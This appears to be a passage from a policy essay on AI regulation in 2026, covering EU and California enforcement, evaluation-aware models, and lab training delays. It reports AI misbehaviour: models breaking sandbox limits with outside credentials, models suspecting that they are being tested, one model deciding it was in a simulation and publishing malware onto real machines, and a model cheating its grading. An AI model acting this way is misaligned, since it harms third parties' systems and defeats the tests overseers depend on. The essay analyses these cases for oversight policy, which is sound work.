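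The best figure on compliance with a binding duty comes from Europe. On August 29, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance. The duty to publish a summary had existed for a year. Some of these companies may not have been breaking the law, because developers of older models have longer to comply. But publishing a summary is one of the EU AI Act's easier duties, and many companies seem to have done nothing about it before they received a formal request.

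Published frameworks let outsiders check whether a company keeps its commitments. In September, a watchdog called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes this as a possible breach of SB 53. This remains an allegation, which the Midas Project could make only because OpenAI had published its commitments.

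California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further, though with older laws. He subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and that Bonta counts 80 known incidents. The state is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

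No court has yet tested these claims. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI also answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even a formal demand from the company's home state did not get investigators what METR's three researchers saw by invitation.

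A court order could change how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53's largest fine is trivial for a company of its size. The disclosure rules may still have helped indirectly, because part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. Florida's attorney general goes further and wants a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If granted, the injunction would put OpenAI under a stricter condition than any American legislature has enacted. But lawsuits like these come after the damage and can take years.

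### When a model recognises the test

Nearly all development rules, in force or proposed, rely on testing, and a rule that permits any model that passes is only as good as the test. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, look like a great improvement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

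But the model was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model would act against its developers' intentions.

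A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without being sure of it, and can suspect a test without behaving differently, but an inspector cannot easily tell whether the suspicion affected its behavior. Suppose an inspector runs 1,000 trials and sees no failures. If all the trials are informative, the inspector can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the model was suspicious in 96% of them and the inspector discounts those, 40 trials remain, and the limit rises to about 7.5%. Getting back to 0.3% would take 25,000 trials. Even that assumes the few unsuspicious cases resemble ordinary use, when they may be atypical.

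The same arithmetic puts an upper limit on how misleading Anthropic's figure could be. If the 96% also applied to Anthropic's test, which is a different one, and the model behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, an overall failure rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of about 78% when it suspected nothing. The true rate is probably far lower, since better training likely explains much of the improvement, but the test result alone can't rule out a rate that high.

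A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it behave worse. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, which would make its plan unacceptable. It then convinced itself that everything was a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real machines. A model that expects to be tested might therefore behave well in tests because it thinks someone is watching, but still cause harm in the real world if it mistakes it for a simulation.

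The law should also say which version of a model has to pass the required test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same test. If a law had required testing only the product, a model that was dangerous inside the company would have passed. A developer that uses the less protected version internally should have to test that version too.

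Testing is still useful. A failed test is strong evidence of danger, because a model has little reason to fake dangerous behaviour. A pass is much weaker evidence, and it gets weaker as models become better at recognising tests. Tests are therefore better used to give regulators grounds to block a model than to give developers an automatic right to proceed. Rules could make a pass one requirement among several, alongside monitoring in real use, and require developers to report how often the model indicated that it might be in a test. But a developer could improve that figure by training the model to stop indicating this, which would not make the model any safer.

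### Would the companies have acted anyway?

The biggest sacrifice for caution so far is Anthropic's decision to postpone the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports that the company wanted stronger protection for its model weights and better alignment before it started, and that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. At the rate METR has measured, the length of task leading models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks, so the delay puts the company at a real disadvantage if its rivals keep going.

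The delay is hard to credit to the law, because no statute required it. Amodei presented it as a choice to meet a higher standard and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic had made similar choices before the summer. In February it threw away three days of training on a model that had learned to cheat its grading. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. SB 53 was already in force by then, but it did not require any of these steps.

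Anthropic also has commercial reasons to protect its weights, which are among its most valuable assets. KTVU reports that Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days before announcing the delay, so it could afford to wait.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). By late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. In September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. The timing suggests that the attack influenced these decisions more than any law did. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, and embarrassment over such an incident can affect even companies that no rule covers.

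Legal pressure may have had some influence on all this. By the time Anthropic announced its delay, the Commission had questioned both companies twice and California had sued OpenAI. A company that expects to explain itself to a judge has a reason to be careful, and its executives may not mention that reason in a blog post. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Suppose someone is 50% confident that the rules matter, and would expect a delay like Anthropic's with a probability of 80% if they do and 60% if they don't. Learning of the delay should raise that person's confidence only to 57%.

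Voluntary restraint also depends on who is in charge and how close the competition is. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause a positive sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left and that nothing guarantees either company will give itself enough time. That careful companies would have acted anyway is therefore a weak argument against a rule, because the rule matters most for companies that would not have acted and for careful ones when they are falling behind their competitors.

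January will provide a better test. If Anthropic has not met its own standard by then and a rival has just released a stronger model, the company will have to choose between waiting longer and starting anyway, and no law now in force would require either.
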